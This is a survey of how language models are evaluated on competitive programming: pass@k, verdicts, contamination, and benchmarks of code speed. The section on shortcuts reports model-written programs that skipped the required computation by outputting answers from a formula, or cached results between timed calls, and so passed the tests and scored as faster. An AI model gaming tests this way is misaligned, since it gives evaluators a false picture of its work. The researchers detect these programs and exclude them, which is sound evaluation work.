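# Evaluating language models on competitive programming beyond pass rates: efficiency, rewording and error analysis

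## How contest programs are judged and scored

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs to solve algorithmic problems in a limited time. A contest usually has between five and ten problems and lasts about three hours, and a server runs each submitted program on tests the contestants cannot see (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). The best-known events are the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students. Codeforces, a website that holds contests every week, had more than 500,000 active users in 2022.

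Researchers test language models on competitive programming problems because a machine can grade the answers without anyone reading the code. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test. The usual score is the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt. This score is easy to compute and compare, but two models with the same score may write programs that run at very different speeds, respond differently when someone rewords a problem, or fail for unrelated reasons.

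### A problem and its tests

*1520D. Same Differences* comes from a 2021 Codeforces contest for less experienced contestants. The program receives an array of n whole numbers, a₁ to aₙ, and must count the pairs of positions i < j for which aⱼ − aᵢ = j − i, meaning that the value rises by as much as the position. The problem statement also specifies the input format and limits n to at most 200,000 and every value to between 1 and n.

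Below the description, the statement gives a few sample tests, here four small arrays with their answers. The answer is 3 for the array 1, 2, 3, because every pair qualifies, and 1 for the array 3, 5, 1, 4, 6, 6. The samples help contestants check that they have understood the task, but a program can pass them and still be wrong. Hidden tests, which include large arrays and awkward cases, decide the result. Li and colleagues built a dataset, CodeContests, whose test problems have on average 1.7 sample tests and 9.4 hidden tests recovered from Codeforces. They generated nearly 200 more per problem by altering existing inputs, partly because Codeforces does not display long tests in full.

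The problem also limits running time to two seconds and memory to 256 megabytes, according to *D. Same Differences*, a blog walkthrough by LONGNEW (2021). LONGNEW dismisses checking the whole array as too slow. An array of 200,000 numbers has 19,999,900,000 pairs, so a program that makes a billion comparisons a second would need about twenty seconds to compare them all.

A faster program uses the fact that aⱼ − aᵢ = j − i exactly when aⱼ − j = aᵢ − i. It computes aᵢ − i once for each position and counts how often each result occurs. A result that occurs m times contributes m(m − 1)/2 pairs. For the sample array 1, 3, 3, 4, the results are 0, 1, 0, 0, and the three zeros give three pairs. This takes one pass over the array, which fits easily into two seconds. Experienced contestants read the bound on n as a hint, because 200,000 is large enough to rule out the pairwise program.

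### From submission to verdict

A judge is a system that compiles a submitted program, runs it on the hidden tests and returns a result, called the verdict. According to *How judging is done*, a guide for contestants from the online judge Kattis, the judge starts the program afresh for each test, always in the same order, and stops at the first error, which it reports. The table lists the main verdicts, each with a program for Same Differences that could receive it.

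| Verdict | What the judge observed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Correct output on every test, within the limits | Counts equal values of aᵢ − i and keeps the total in a 64-bit integer |
| Wrong answer | The program finished in time but its output was incorrect | Uses the same method with a 32-bit total, which overflows |
| Time limit exceeded | The program ran too long on some test | Compares every pair |
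| Memory limit exceeded | The program tried to use too much memory | Stores a table with an entry for every pair |
| Runtime error | The program crashed | A Java program that uses aᵢ − i, which can be negative, as an array index |
| Compile error | The source code did not compile | Leaves out a semicolon |

Kattis applies the time limit to each test separately. Under a two-second limit, a program that takes 1.94, 1.28 and 1.74 seconds on three tests stays within the limit, but a program that takes 2.04 seconds on any one test exceeds it. Kattis measures total processor time, so splitting the work over several threads does not reduce the measured time.

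A verdict gives little detail about what is wrong with a program. Since judging stops at the first error, a program with the verdict wrong answer may also be too slow on a later test. A program that exceeds the time limit may also compute the wrong thing, because the judge never inspects its output. Kattis warns that a program that asks for too much memory sometimes crashes first and receives a runtime error instead of a memory limit verdict. One verdict can also have many causes. Codeforces' explanations, which Codeflaws' defect table reproduces, list array overruns, division by zero, stack overflow and misused pointers as possible reasons for a runtime error.

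Most research benchmarks replace the contest site's judge with one of their own. LiveCodeBench (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) draws its problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. It leaves out problems that accept several correct answers, since its grader compares each output with a single expected one. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026) reimplemented this grading for 131 of the problems, which have a median of 3 public and 40 private tests. It allowed six seconds of processor time per test, three times what Codeforces allows for the problem Same Differences. The new grader gave the same verdict as LiveCodeBench's official grader on all but one of 2,069 programs. The exception had a test that ran right at the six-second limit, where the verdict depends partly on the machine.

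In *ProBench*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) instead submitted every program to the original contest site. The full tests are usually private, so this is the only way to use them.

### Problem ratings

Codeforces rates each problem's difficulty on the same scale as its contestants, using a system similar to Elo in chess. A contestant has roughly even odds of solving a problem rated at their own level. Problem ratings run from 800 to 3500. The problem Same Differences is rated 1200, and Li and colleagues estimated that their system, AlphaCode, would have a contestant rating of 1238, above 72% of recently active users at the time.

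Benchmarks turn these ratings into labels such as "easy" and "hard", but their cutoffs differ widely. In ProBench, Yang and colleagues label every Codeforces problem rated up to 1500 easy. In LiveCodeBench, Jain and colleagues wanted problems that the models of 2024 could at least sometimes solve, so they excluded everything rated above 1300 and labelled problems between 1000 and 1300 hard. Given its rating, Same Differences would be easy in ProBench and hard in LiveCodeBench.

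The mix of easy and hard problems can change a score as much as the choice of model. QwQ-32B-Preview, the best of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested in early 2025, solved 20.93% of all problems on the first attempt, but 40.66% of the easy ones, 2.62% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

A language model usually writes a different program each time it receives the same problem, so a single attempt is a noisy measurement. To address this, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper on OpenAI's early coding model Codex, uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. Pass@1 is therefore single-attempt accuracy.

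The direct way to measure pass@5 would be to draw five programs and see whether any of them passes. That gives only a yes or a no for each problem, and the result fluctuates a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of programs and count the c that pass. They then work out how often a random choice of k programs from the n would contain no correct one. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k programs from n, and C(n − c, k) of those choices consist of failures only. For one problem the estimate is

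pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for Same Differences and the judge accepts three. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and 21 of those choices contain only rejected programs, so the pass@5 estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

Chen and colleagues show that treating 0.30 as the model's true success rate, and so computing 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, gives a biased estimate. The 0.30 is an estimate from ten samples, and the chance of k failures in a row, (1 − p)ᵏ, is a curve that bends upward. Guessing p too low therefore raises the failure chance by more than guessing it too high by the same amount lowers it, so on average this method makes a model look worse than it is. The counting formula gives the right value in the long run because any k of the n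 independent samples are as good as k fresh ones, and the formula averages over all such choices.

The pass@k formula still requires many samples per problem. If three of ten sampled programs succeed, every choice of eight includes a success, so the formula gives a pass@8 of exactly 1. But a model with a true success rate of 0.30 would fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and reported pass@k only for k up to 100.

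The choice of k greatly affects the score. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, with one sample per problem, and 70.2% with a hundred. Reaching the higher figure requires running the hidden tests on all hundred programs and keeping one that works, which no contestant can do. Li and colleagues therefore let AlphaCode generate any number of programs but submit only ten per problem, chosen without using the hidden tests. Both kinds of score remain in use. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), for instance, reports a pass@8 of 73.02% for Seed 2.0 Pro on five ICPC contests from late 2025, a score that should not be compared with another model's pass@1.

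Pass@1 and pass@k are most informative together. A model that always solves the same three problems out of ten and never solves the others has a pass@1 of 0.30, and so does a model that solves each of the ten problems in 30% of its attempts. With five attempts per problem, the first model's pass@5 is still 0.30, while the second's is 0.83.

### What one pass rate leaves out

Even a precise pass rate records only whether programs passed. The Python solution to Same Differences on the page quoted above keeps its counts in a hash table. A C++ program can keep them in a plain array and run many times faster. Both finish within the time limit and add the same amount to pass@1. If the tests are weak, passing programs can differ in speed far more. With no array longer than 5,000 numbers, the pairwise program needs at most 12.5 million comparisons and also passes. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) point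 out more generally in *AlgoBench* that pass@k cannot distinguish a suitable algorithm from a slower one that finishes within a generous time limit.

Pass rates also don't show how much a model depends on a problem's wording. Same Differences could be reworded to describe a row of plants, numbered from left to right, and ask for the number of pairs in which the plant further right is taller by exactly one centimetre for each place between them. If the input format stays the same, the same programs are correct. A model might solve the original eight times in ten and the plant version only twice, because only the bare equation matches a pattern from its training. A benchmark that contains only the original would record 0.80. There is early evidence that presentation matters. When Li and colleagues gave a small version of AlphaCode simplified descriptions of selected problems, the share of correct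 programs rose from 3.0% to 15.7%. That model is long out of date, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones.

Programs that fail for very different reasons also get the same score of zero. The pairwise program exceeds the time limit because the model that wrote it never found the rearrangement, and fixing it requires a new algorithm. The program with the 32-bit total uses the right algorithm but gives a wrong answer because the total can overflow. If the array is 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 200,000, every pair qualifies and the answer is almost 20 billion, while a signed 32-bit integer can hold only about 2.1 billion. The C++ solution on *1520D. Same Differences* uses 64-bit integers for this count, and changing one type in the faulty program would fix it.

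### Contamination and dated problems

A pass rate is evidence of problem-solving only if the model has not already seen the solution. Contest problems, their editorials (the setters' explanations of the intended algorithm) and many accepted programs are public, so developers who train models on large parts of the web will collect some of this material. The presence of a test problem or its solutions in a model's training data is called contamination. A model that has seen the solution to Same Differences can write it out without working out the rearrangement.

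*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents an extreme case of benchmark memorization from November 2026. Its experiment gave base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, a few solved examples and one HumanEval problem, then let them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other HumanEval problems word for word in their original order, including the reference solutions and a typo. Across all runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Counting every reproduced problem as wrong cut the ERNIE model's score from 100 to 3.66. The model might have solved some of those problems unaided, so 3.66 is a lower bound. HumanEval is also easy to memorize because it is small and fixed and has been public since 2021.

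Benchmarks now date their problems to avoid testing models on ones they may have seen in training. Li and colleagues trained AlphaCode only on data that was public by 14 July 2021 and tested it on problems published after 21 September. LiveCodeBench records the contest date of every problem, so anyone can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. The dates also revealed likely contamination. GPT-4o did considerably worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onward, which matched its stated training cutoff, and a DeepSeek model's performance dropped in the same way on problems from after August 2023.

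A drop of this kind suggests contamination but does not prove it, because later contests may be harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) corrects for difficulty with comparison models whose training data extend past every problem in the set. If those models also do worse on later problems, the later problems are probably harder. After this correction, DeepSeek-V3-0324 showed an unexplained advantage of 0.051 on older problems, with a confidence interval that included zero. Its largest gaps were in April and May 2024, not at its July cutoff, and the paper does not claim to have detected leakage. *InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of problems in which the program exchanges queries and answers with the judge while it runs, found no sudden fall in performance by problem release year for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. This is weak evidence against contamination,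 since contamination spread evenly over many years would also produce a smooth curve.

Using release dates to exclude problems a model may have trained on also works only while new problems keep arriving. *USA* (2026) describes LiveCodeBench's sixth release as holding 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, and a model trained on later data may have been trained on any of them. A live contest is the cleanest test because its problems are not yet public. The system in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) ran during the 2026 IOI, so its developers had no contest problems to filter out of the training data.

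By 2026 the pass rate on LiveCodeBench had also largely stopped separating the leading models, so the other measurements matter more. On 1 September 2026, *LiveCodeBench* (2026), the results page of the testing company Vals AI, listed a best score of 90.52%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and 35 other models at 85% or more. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models. One response is to write harder problems, as in *BenchEvolver* (2026), which reports that frontier models score over 99% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems but have a pass@1 of 27.5% to 62.6% on its own harder set of 91. A harder set separates the models again, but its pass rate still gives a fast program the same credit as one that is barely fast enough.

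## Timing accepted programs

To compare the speed of accepted programs, meaning those that passed every test, researchers rerun them on a fixed set of inputs and record each one's running time and memory use. Some also record energy use. A tenth of a second can be slow for one problem and fast for another, so each study converts its measurements into a score, and the choice of score can change which model ranks first.

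### Taking the measurements

Many contest programs finish within milliseconds, so factors other than the algorithm account for much of the measured time. Other processes share the processor, and its clock speed changes with load and heat. Python and Java programs spend time starting their language's runtime before they run any of the submitted code. Java and JavaScript runtimes also recompile frequently run code during execution, so the first calls of a function are slower than later ones.

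Researchers therefore isolate each run. *EffiBench-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ran every program in its own container and bound the containers to separate processor cores so that no two runs competed for the same core. Its profiler took a reading every 0.1 milliseconds, often enough to catch brief peaks in memory use.

Memory use has two common measures. Peak memory is the largest amount a program holds at any moment, and it determines whether the program fits on a small device. The memory integral adds up memory use over the whole run, ∫M(t)dt, so a program that holds 100 megabytes for two seconds scores the same as one that holds 200 megabytes for one second. The integral grows with running time, so it partly repeats the time measurement.

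Researchers can measure a program's energy use by reading counters built into the processor. Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) did this in *PerfArena* on an Intel machine whose counters update about once a millisecond. They measured short programs over at least a second, which keeps the error from the update interval to 0.1% or less.

### Noise in online judge timings

LeetCode reports a running time for every accepted submission, which researchers could use instead of building their own timing system. Rua and colleagues checked these readings by submitting each program five times. The largest reading was typically 1.26 times the smallest, and in the worst case 8.5 times. Memory readings were much steadier, with a median ratio of 1.05.

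Noise of this size can hide the differences researchers want to measure. On LeetCode problems, the average gap between the fastest model in PerfArena and its rivals ranges from 14% to 61%. A single timing from the judge therefore cannot reliably rank two programs whose true speeds differ by 20%. Rua and colleagues used LeetCode only for verdicts and timed the accepted programs on their own machine.

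A private machine reduces noise but doesn't remove it. PIE, a 2024 benchmark of program optimization, found an average "speedup" of 1.12 times between identical programs on real hardware, according to Rua and colleagues. PIE switched to a simulated processor, which gives stable timings but can't measure the energy use of a real machine.

### Scores that use reference solutions

Most scores compare a program with one or more correct programs, called reference solutions. Suppose the reference solution for the problem Same Differences takes 0.10 seconds on the test inputs and a model's accepted program takes 0.15 seconds.

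Huang, Qing and colleagues (2024), in *EffiBench*, divide the program's time by that of the reference and average over the N accepted programs:

normalized execution time = (1/N) Σ T_model / T_reference.

The example program scores 1.5, meaning it takes one and a half times as long. The same formula works for peak memory and for the memory integral. The ratio has no upper limit, so a few extremely slow programs can dominate the average.

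Qing and colleagues turn the fraction over and cap it at 1:

score = min(1, T_reference / T_model), or 0 if the program fails.

The example program now scores 0.67. The cap stops an exceptionally fast program from making up for several slow ones. This average covers all problems, including those the model failed.

Mercury, which Du and colleagues published in 2024, compares a program with a range of human solutions, about 18 for each of its 256 LeetCode tasks. Its score is called Beyond. If t is the program's running time and the human solutions took between t_min and t_max, then

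Beyond = (t_max − t) / (t_max − t_min).

Times outside the range count as its nearest end, and a failed program scores 0. If the human solutions to Same Differences took between 0.10 and 0.50 seconds, the example program scores 0.35/0.40, or about 0.88. The score depends heavily on the slowest human solution. If that solution had taken 0.20 seconds, the same program would score only 0.50.

ENAMEL, by Qiu and colleagues, covers 142 of the HumanEval tasks and uses an expert-written reference for each. A program scores points for the time it leaves unused before a time limit L, relative to the time the reference leaves unused:

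e = max(0, L − t) / (L − t_reference).

With a limit of 0.20 seconds, twice the reference time, the example program scores 0.05/0.10 = 0.50. A program that runs faster than the reference can score above 1, and an incorrect one scores 0. ENAMEL calculates this score at several input sizes and takes a weighted average.

The benchmark's headline measure, eff@k, extends pass@k to speed. It estimates the expected score of the best of k sampled programs. With n samples sorted from the lowest score e₁ to the highest eₙ,

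eff@k = Σ C(r − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k) · eᵣ, summed over r from k to n.

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k programs in which program r is the best. If the three correct programs in the earlier example of ten score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, then eff@1 is the average over all ten, 0.17, and eff@5 is about 0.64, compared with a pass@5 of 0.92. If every correct program scored 1, eff@k would equal pass@k.

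EvalPerf, by Liu and colleagues, avoids the clock and counts the instructions that the processor executes. It sorts reference solutions for each of its 121 tasks into levels of efficiency. The differential performance score (DPS) is the share of these solutions that a new program matches or beats:

DPS = reference solutions at levels the program reaches / all reference solutions.

Suppose eight reference solutions fall into a slow level with two programs, a middle level with four and a fast level with two. A new program that reaches the middle level has a DPS of 6/8, or 75%. A second version of the score, DPS_norm, counts levels instead of programs, so a level with many programs carries no extra weight. The new program's DPS_norm is 2/3.

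Instruction counts barely change from run to run, which makes small differences easier to detect. But they weight every instruction equally, even though fetching a value from main memory can take far longer than adding two numbers. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed techniques for improving generated code and retested many of them. In about half the cases, techniques meant to improve efficiency reduced running time but not instruction counts, so whether a technique appears to work can depend on which measure is used.

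| Score | Example program | Best result | A failed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench's time ratio | 1.5 | 1 or lower | Does not count |
| EffiBench-X's time score | 0.67 | 1 | Scores 0 |
| Mercury's Beyond | 0.88 | 1 | Scores 0 |
| ENAMEL's eff@1 | 0.50 | 1 or higher | Scores 0 |
| EvalPerf's DPS | 75% | 100% | Does not count |

Every row uses the same example program, though its DPS also depends on the invented set of eight reference solutions. Code of the same speed can therefore have a Beyond score of 0.88 and an eff@1 score of 0.50.

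### EffiBench's results from 2024

EffiBench was an early attempt to measure speed at scale, and the models it tested are now outdated. It used 1,000 LeetCode problems, each with a top-starred Python solution from the site's discussion forum as the reference, and tested 42 models on 100 inputs per problem. GPT-4's accepted programs took on average 3.12 times as long as the references, and its slowest took 13.89 times as long. Huang and colleagues suspect that training data explains the gap, because models see many more correct but ordinary solutions than optimal ones.

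However, the gap is suspiciously uniform. On 210 problems that seven commercial models all solved, each model's programs averaged between 3.05 and 3.27 times the reference's running time and exactly 1.90 times its peak memory. At most 0.5% of any model's programs took more than five times as long as the reference. If poor algorithms caused most of the gap, the ratios should vary much more between problems. A fixed overhead in the generated programs but not in the references, such as loading extra libraries, would produce this pattern. The models' algorithms may therefore account for less of the threefold slowdown than it seems.

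### The selection effect

Averaging speed over accepted programs favours models that solve only easy problems. Each number in the following example is a program's running time divided by the reference solution's running time.

| Problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Easy problem 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Hard problem 1 | Failed | 2.0 |
| Hard problem 2 | Failed | 2.2 |
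| Average over problems the model solved | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Average over problems both solved | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Model B wrote the faster program on both problems that the two models solved. Its average is worse than Model A's (1.6 against 1.2) only because it also solved two hard problems, where matching the reference is more difficult.

In EffiBench, StarCoder2-15B had the lowest average time ratio, 2.59, but solved only 0.7% of the problems. Huang and colleagues explain that weaker models solve mainly simple problems, where efficient code is easier to write. The same effect distorted a comparison between two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The later version solved more problems, 49.3% against 42.3%, but its higher average ratio, 3.40 against 3.18, made its code look slower. On the 210 shared problems, it was level with the earlier version or slightly faster, at 3.07 against 3.10.

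Restricting the comparison to shared problems leaves out the hard problems that only the stronger model solved, and the shared set shrinks with every model added. Huang and colleagues couldn't make this comparison for the open models because those models solved too few problems in common.

Giving failed programs a score of zero removes the advantage of skipping hard problems, but it combines speed and correctness in one number. Under EffiBench-X's formula, Model A in the table scores 0.42 and Model B scores 0.69. A model that solves 60% of the problems at the reference speed gets the same score, 0.60, as a model that solves all of them with programs that take 1.67 times as long as the reference.

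### EffiBench-X: six languages

Compiled languages such as C++ and Go leave more choices about memory and data layout to the programmer than Python does, so a model that writes fast code in one language may not do so in another. Qing and colleagues tested 26 models in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Ruby and Go on 623 contest problems, more than half of them from LeetCode. They favoured problems released after October 2023 to limit contamination. The reference for each problem and language was the fastest accepted solution they could find, so the models had to match an optimized program. Where a language had no human solution, OpenAI's o3-mini translated one from another language, so some of the "human" references are partly machine-written.

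Qwen3-32B had the highest time score, 62.21%, which Qing and colleagues describe as about 62% of human efficiency. But the score counts every failure as zero, and the model solved only 70.41% of the problems. Dividing 62.21 by 70.41 shows that its accepted programs averaged about 88%. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 79.43% of the problems but had a time score of 47.82%, so its accepted programs averaged only about 60%. Most of Qwen's shortfall from 100% therefore came from failed programs, while most of Gemini's came from accepted programs that ran slowly.

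Qing and colleagues also published results without the cap at 1, in which the median program by Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran at 97% of the reference speed and about a fifth of its programs were faster than the reference. The most common cause of slow code from GPT-4o was a poor choice of algorithm, at 37.1%, while slow code from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly more often due to repeated computation and clumsy implementation.

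Scores were generally higher in Python, Ruby and JavaScript than in Java, C++ and Go. DeepSeek-R1 scored 67.30% in Python and 52.23% in Java, although it solved almost the same share of problems in both, so unsolved problems don't explain the difference. Some of it is noise, because when Qing and colleagues ran the same programs three times, the Python score varied by less than half a point but the Java score ranged from 52.23% to 57.56%.

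The repeated runs also make it unclear which model ranks first. DeepSeek-R1's overall score ranged from 61.33% to 63.55% over three runs and averaged 62.45%, slightly above Qwen3-32B's 62.21%. Qing and colleagues reported the lowest of these scores for DeepSeek-R1 in their main table, which placed it below Qwen3-32B, and did not repeat the measurement for Qwen3-32B.

### How PerfArena chooses problems and times programs

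PerfArena, from November 2026, is the most careful of these studies and the only one with recent models. Rua and colleagues tested 13 models in C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and TypeScript, and measured 9,455 correct programs. The programs solve 99 LeetCode problems and ten more computationally intensive tasks from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a public collection of programs for comparing programming languages.

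On many LeetCode problems every correct program is nearly instant, so timing reveals nothing. To find more informative problems, Rua and colleagues started with 1,973 and collected the distribution of running times that LeetCode publishes for accepted Python submissions. They kept a problem only if

- the median submission took at least 10 milliseconds,
- a slow submission (95th percentile) took at least 10 milliseconds longer than a fast one (10th percentile), and
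- the times fell into at least 15 of LeetCode's intervals.

They also removed problems that LeetCode times unreliably and those behind its paywall, which left 864. They ranked these by the ratio of the slow time to the fast time and took the top 33 from each of LeetCode's three difficulty levels. This selection makes differences between models easier to see, but it probably also makes the average gaps in PerfArena larger than they would be on randomly chosen LeetCode problems.

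A single call on a small LeetCode input can take only microseconds, so PerfArena calls a program on the same input repeatedly for 1.5 seconds. It ignores the first 30% of that time, while caches fill and the runtime recompiles the code, and divides the remaining time by the number of completed calls. The problems have about 93 tests each, too many to time this way. Rua and colleagues grouped tests that put similar demands on the processor and kept a representative of each group, plus the test that used the most energy. This left about five tests per problem. When they timed 20 sets of programs on all the tests they had profiled, they found that using the smaller selection changed which program was faster in only 1.5% of pairs.

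The ten heavier tasks include simulating planetary orbits and drawing the Mandelbrot set. For these tasks, PerfArena times the whole program, including start-up, on an input large enough that a C++ program runs for about a second.

Each time and energy measurement is repeated seven times. On the LeetCode problems, a program's seven readings typically have a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 1.3%. The 95% confidence interval for their mean is therefore about ±1.2% (2.447 × 1.3% / √7), where 2.447 is the t-distribution factor that allows for the small number of runs. Readings vary more on the heavier tasks, where the interval is ±2.6%.

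### Ranking by duels

Rua and colleagues compare two programs only if they solve the same problem in the same language, so a model that succeeds more often in C++ gains no advantage from that language's speed. Each such pair of programs from two models gives one duel, which the faster program wins. Failures produce no duel and count only in pass@1. This method handles the selection effect separately for each pair of models, so a weak model doesn't shrink the set of problems used to compare two strong ones.

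If the two times differ by less than a certain margin, the duel is a tie and each model gets half a win. Both measurements contain noise, so the margin is √2 times the uncertainty of a single measurement, or 1.7% on LeetCode problems and 3.7% on the heavier tasks. A program that takes 103 milliseconds therefore loses to one that takes 100 on a LeetCode problem but ties with it on a heavier task.

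A Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their games, turns the duels into a ranking. It gives each model i a strength sᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

The strengths are the values that best fit the results of all the duels. If one model has strength 2 and two others have strength 1, the first beats each of the others with probability 2/3. PerfArena reports each model's win probability, which is its average chance of beating the other models. In this example, it is 67% for the strongest model and 42% for the other two.

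A win probability doesn't show how large the wins are, so Rua and colleagues also divide one model's time by the other's in every duel and take the geometric mean of these ratios. In this mean, a program that is twice as slow and one that is twice as fast cancel out.

### Results for 13 models

GPT-6 Astra wrote the fastest code overall. When each of the other models was compared with it on problems both had solved, the other models' programs took 1.14 to 1.61 times as long on LeetCode problems and 1.2 to 3.61 times as long on the heavier tasks. The time ratio in the table is a program's run time divided by that of the fastest correct program from any of the 13 models.

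| Model | LeetCode pass@1 | LeetCode time ratio | LeetCode win probability | Heavier tasks win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.7% | 1.73 | 62% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 1.97 | 58% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 1.96 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.1% | 2.10 | 54% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 98.0% | 2.00 | 53% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.1% | 2.10 | 53% | 61% |
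| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.8% | 1.94 | 51% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 2.07 | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5% | 1.90 | 47% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.1% | 2.10 | 46% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97.4% | 2.37 | 43% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.1% | 2.32 | 39% | 29% |
| Grok 4.6 | 98.4% | 2.72 | 39% | 45% |

No model is consistently the fastest. Even GPT-6 Astra's LeetCode programs took on average 1.73 times as long as the fastest program for the same problem and language, and its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on these problems is not statistically significant. The gaps are larger on the heavier tasks, but the evidence for how the models rank is weaker because there are only ten of these tasks. Seven other models are statistically tied with GPT-6 Astra there, including GPT-5.4 mini, which solved only 24 of the 70 combinations of task and language and so was in few duels.

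The selection effect also appears in a current model, GPT-5.4 mini. Its LeetCode time ratio of 1.90 is the second best, but it ranks ninth by win probability. It failed 80 of the 693 problem-language combinations, 62 of them on hard problems, and the ratio excludes all 80.

The models' ranking also depends on the programming language. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest win probability in Python and PHP, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest in the other five languages. Claude Opus 5.5 led by one percentage point in Python and by 13 in PHP (68% to 55%). Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked second in C++ and tenth in Python.

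Pass rates are a poor guide to speed among these models. Grok 4.6 solved 98.4% of the LeetCode problems but wrote the slowest code. Across all 13 models, the correlation between pass@1 and the win probability for speed is 0.59, which is not significant after Rua and colleagues correct for multiple tests. With so few models, a moderate link is still possible. Kadam found a similar result with 13 current models on other benchmarks, where security and maintainability improved with capability but efficiency did not.

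At the top of the range, price is no better a guide to how fast programs run. A correct LeetCode program from Claude Fable 5.1 cost 2.6 times as much as one from GPT-6 Astra but did not run faster.

Energy gave nearly the same ranking as time, largely because the processor's power draw hardly changed from one LeetCode program to another, so a program that ran longer used proportionally more energy. The two rankings still differed on individual problems. The fastest program also used the least energy in 64% of the LeetCode comparisons and 80% of the heavier ones. On the heavier tasks, some of the fastest programs used both processor cores and drew more power while they ran.

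The models were nearly tied on peak memory for LeetCode problems, each winning between 49% and 51% of its duels. The programming language's runtime may take up most of the memory, making it hard to see how much the program itself uses.

### Shortcuts, missing humans and single samples

A very fast program may have avoided the work it was meant to do. One of the heavier tasks is to build and walk through many binary trees, but four programs computed the expected output from a formula without building any. They ran 22 to 262 times faster than the fastest program that built the trees. For the planet simulation, a Python program by Claude Opus 5.5 compiled C code and called it, which made it 64 times faster than the next best. All five programs passed the tests. Rua and colleagues found them by reviewing every program that ran at least twice as fast as the median for its task and language, and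 removed them from the speed rankings.

Calling a program repeatedly on the same input creates another loophole, because the program can store its answer and return it on the next call. Rua and colleagues found 31 LeetCode programs that kept results between calls, but removing them hardly changed the ranking.

PerfArena can't show whether the models write faster code than people, because it has no human reference solutions. The human solutions in its LeetCode collection are all in Python, and the largest open multi-language collection covers at most 29 of the 99 problems in most languages. Many human programs for the heavier tasks contain processor-specific instructions and won't run unchanged on another machine. EffiBench-X does compare models with human experts, but its newest models date from 2025.

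Each model also wrote only one program per problem and language. Averaging over 99 problems removes much of the luck from the overall ranking, but it does not show how often a model finds the fast solution to a given problem. That would require several samples per problem and a measure like eff@k.

Rua and colleagues consider contamination almost certain, since many of the fastest solutions are public too. The models could therefore write slower code for new problems.

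## Testing how running time grows with input size

Timing a program on a fixed set of inputs doesn't show how it will perform on larger ones. Two programs can seem equally fast on an array of 100 numbers, but on an array of 200,000, one can finish almost at once while the other takes several minutes. Some researchers therefore run each program on inputs of increasing size and estimate how quickly its running time grows.

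### Time complexity

A program's time complexity describes how its number of steps grows with the size of its input, n. For the problem Same Differences, comparing every position in the array with every other takes about n² steps. Sorting the values aᵢ − i, which puts equal ones side by side, takes about n log₂ n steps. The table assumes a machine that performs 100 million steps a second.

| n | Steps, all pairs | Time | Steps, sorting | Time |
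|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0001 s | 664 | 0.000007 s |
| 5,000 | 25 million | 0.25 s | 61,000 | 0.0006 s |
| 200,000 | 40 billion | 400 s | 3.5 million | 0.04 s |

At n = 100, timing can't distinguish the two programs, because both finish in far less time than Python takes to start. At n = 200,000, the sorting program is more than 11,000 times faster.

Computer scientists write growth rates in big-O notation. A running time T(n) is O(n²) if there is a constant c such that T(n) ≤ c·n² for every sufficiently large n. Comparing each pair only once halves the work, but the program is still O(n²) because halving the work changes only the constant. Big-O gives only an upper bound, so the sorting program is O(n²) as well as O(n log n), but programmers usually mean the tightest bound. They say that programs with the same tightest bound are in the same complexity class.

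### Estimating growth from timing runs

If running time follows T = C·nᵏ, then log T = log C + k log n, so the measurements form a straight line on logarithmic axes and its slope is k. A program that takes one second at n = 10,000 and four seconds at n = 20,000 has a slope of 2, which suggests quadratic growth. Over the same range, an n log n program's running time grows by a factor of 2.15, so its slope is 1.1. When timings are noisy, that is hard to distinguish from a linear program's slope of 1.

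*SwiftSolve* (2025), a system in which several components work together to write and repair contest programs, uses this slope to classify programs. It labels a program linear if the slope is between 0.5 and 1.5, and quadratic if it is between 1.5 and 2.5, so a program with a clean n log n curve is labeled linear. When the slope is near a boundary, the fit is poor, or the input sizes span less than a factor of ten, the system asks GPT-4.1 to choose a class instead.

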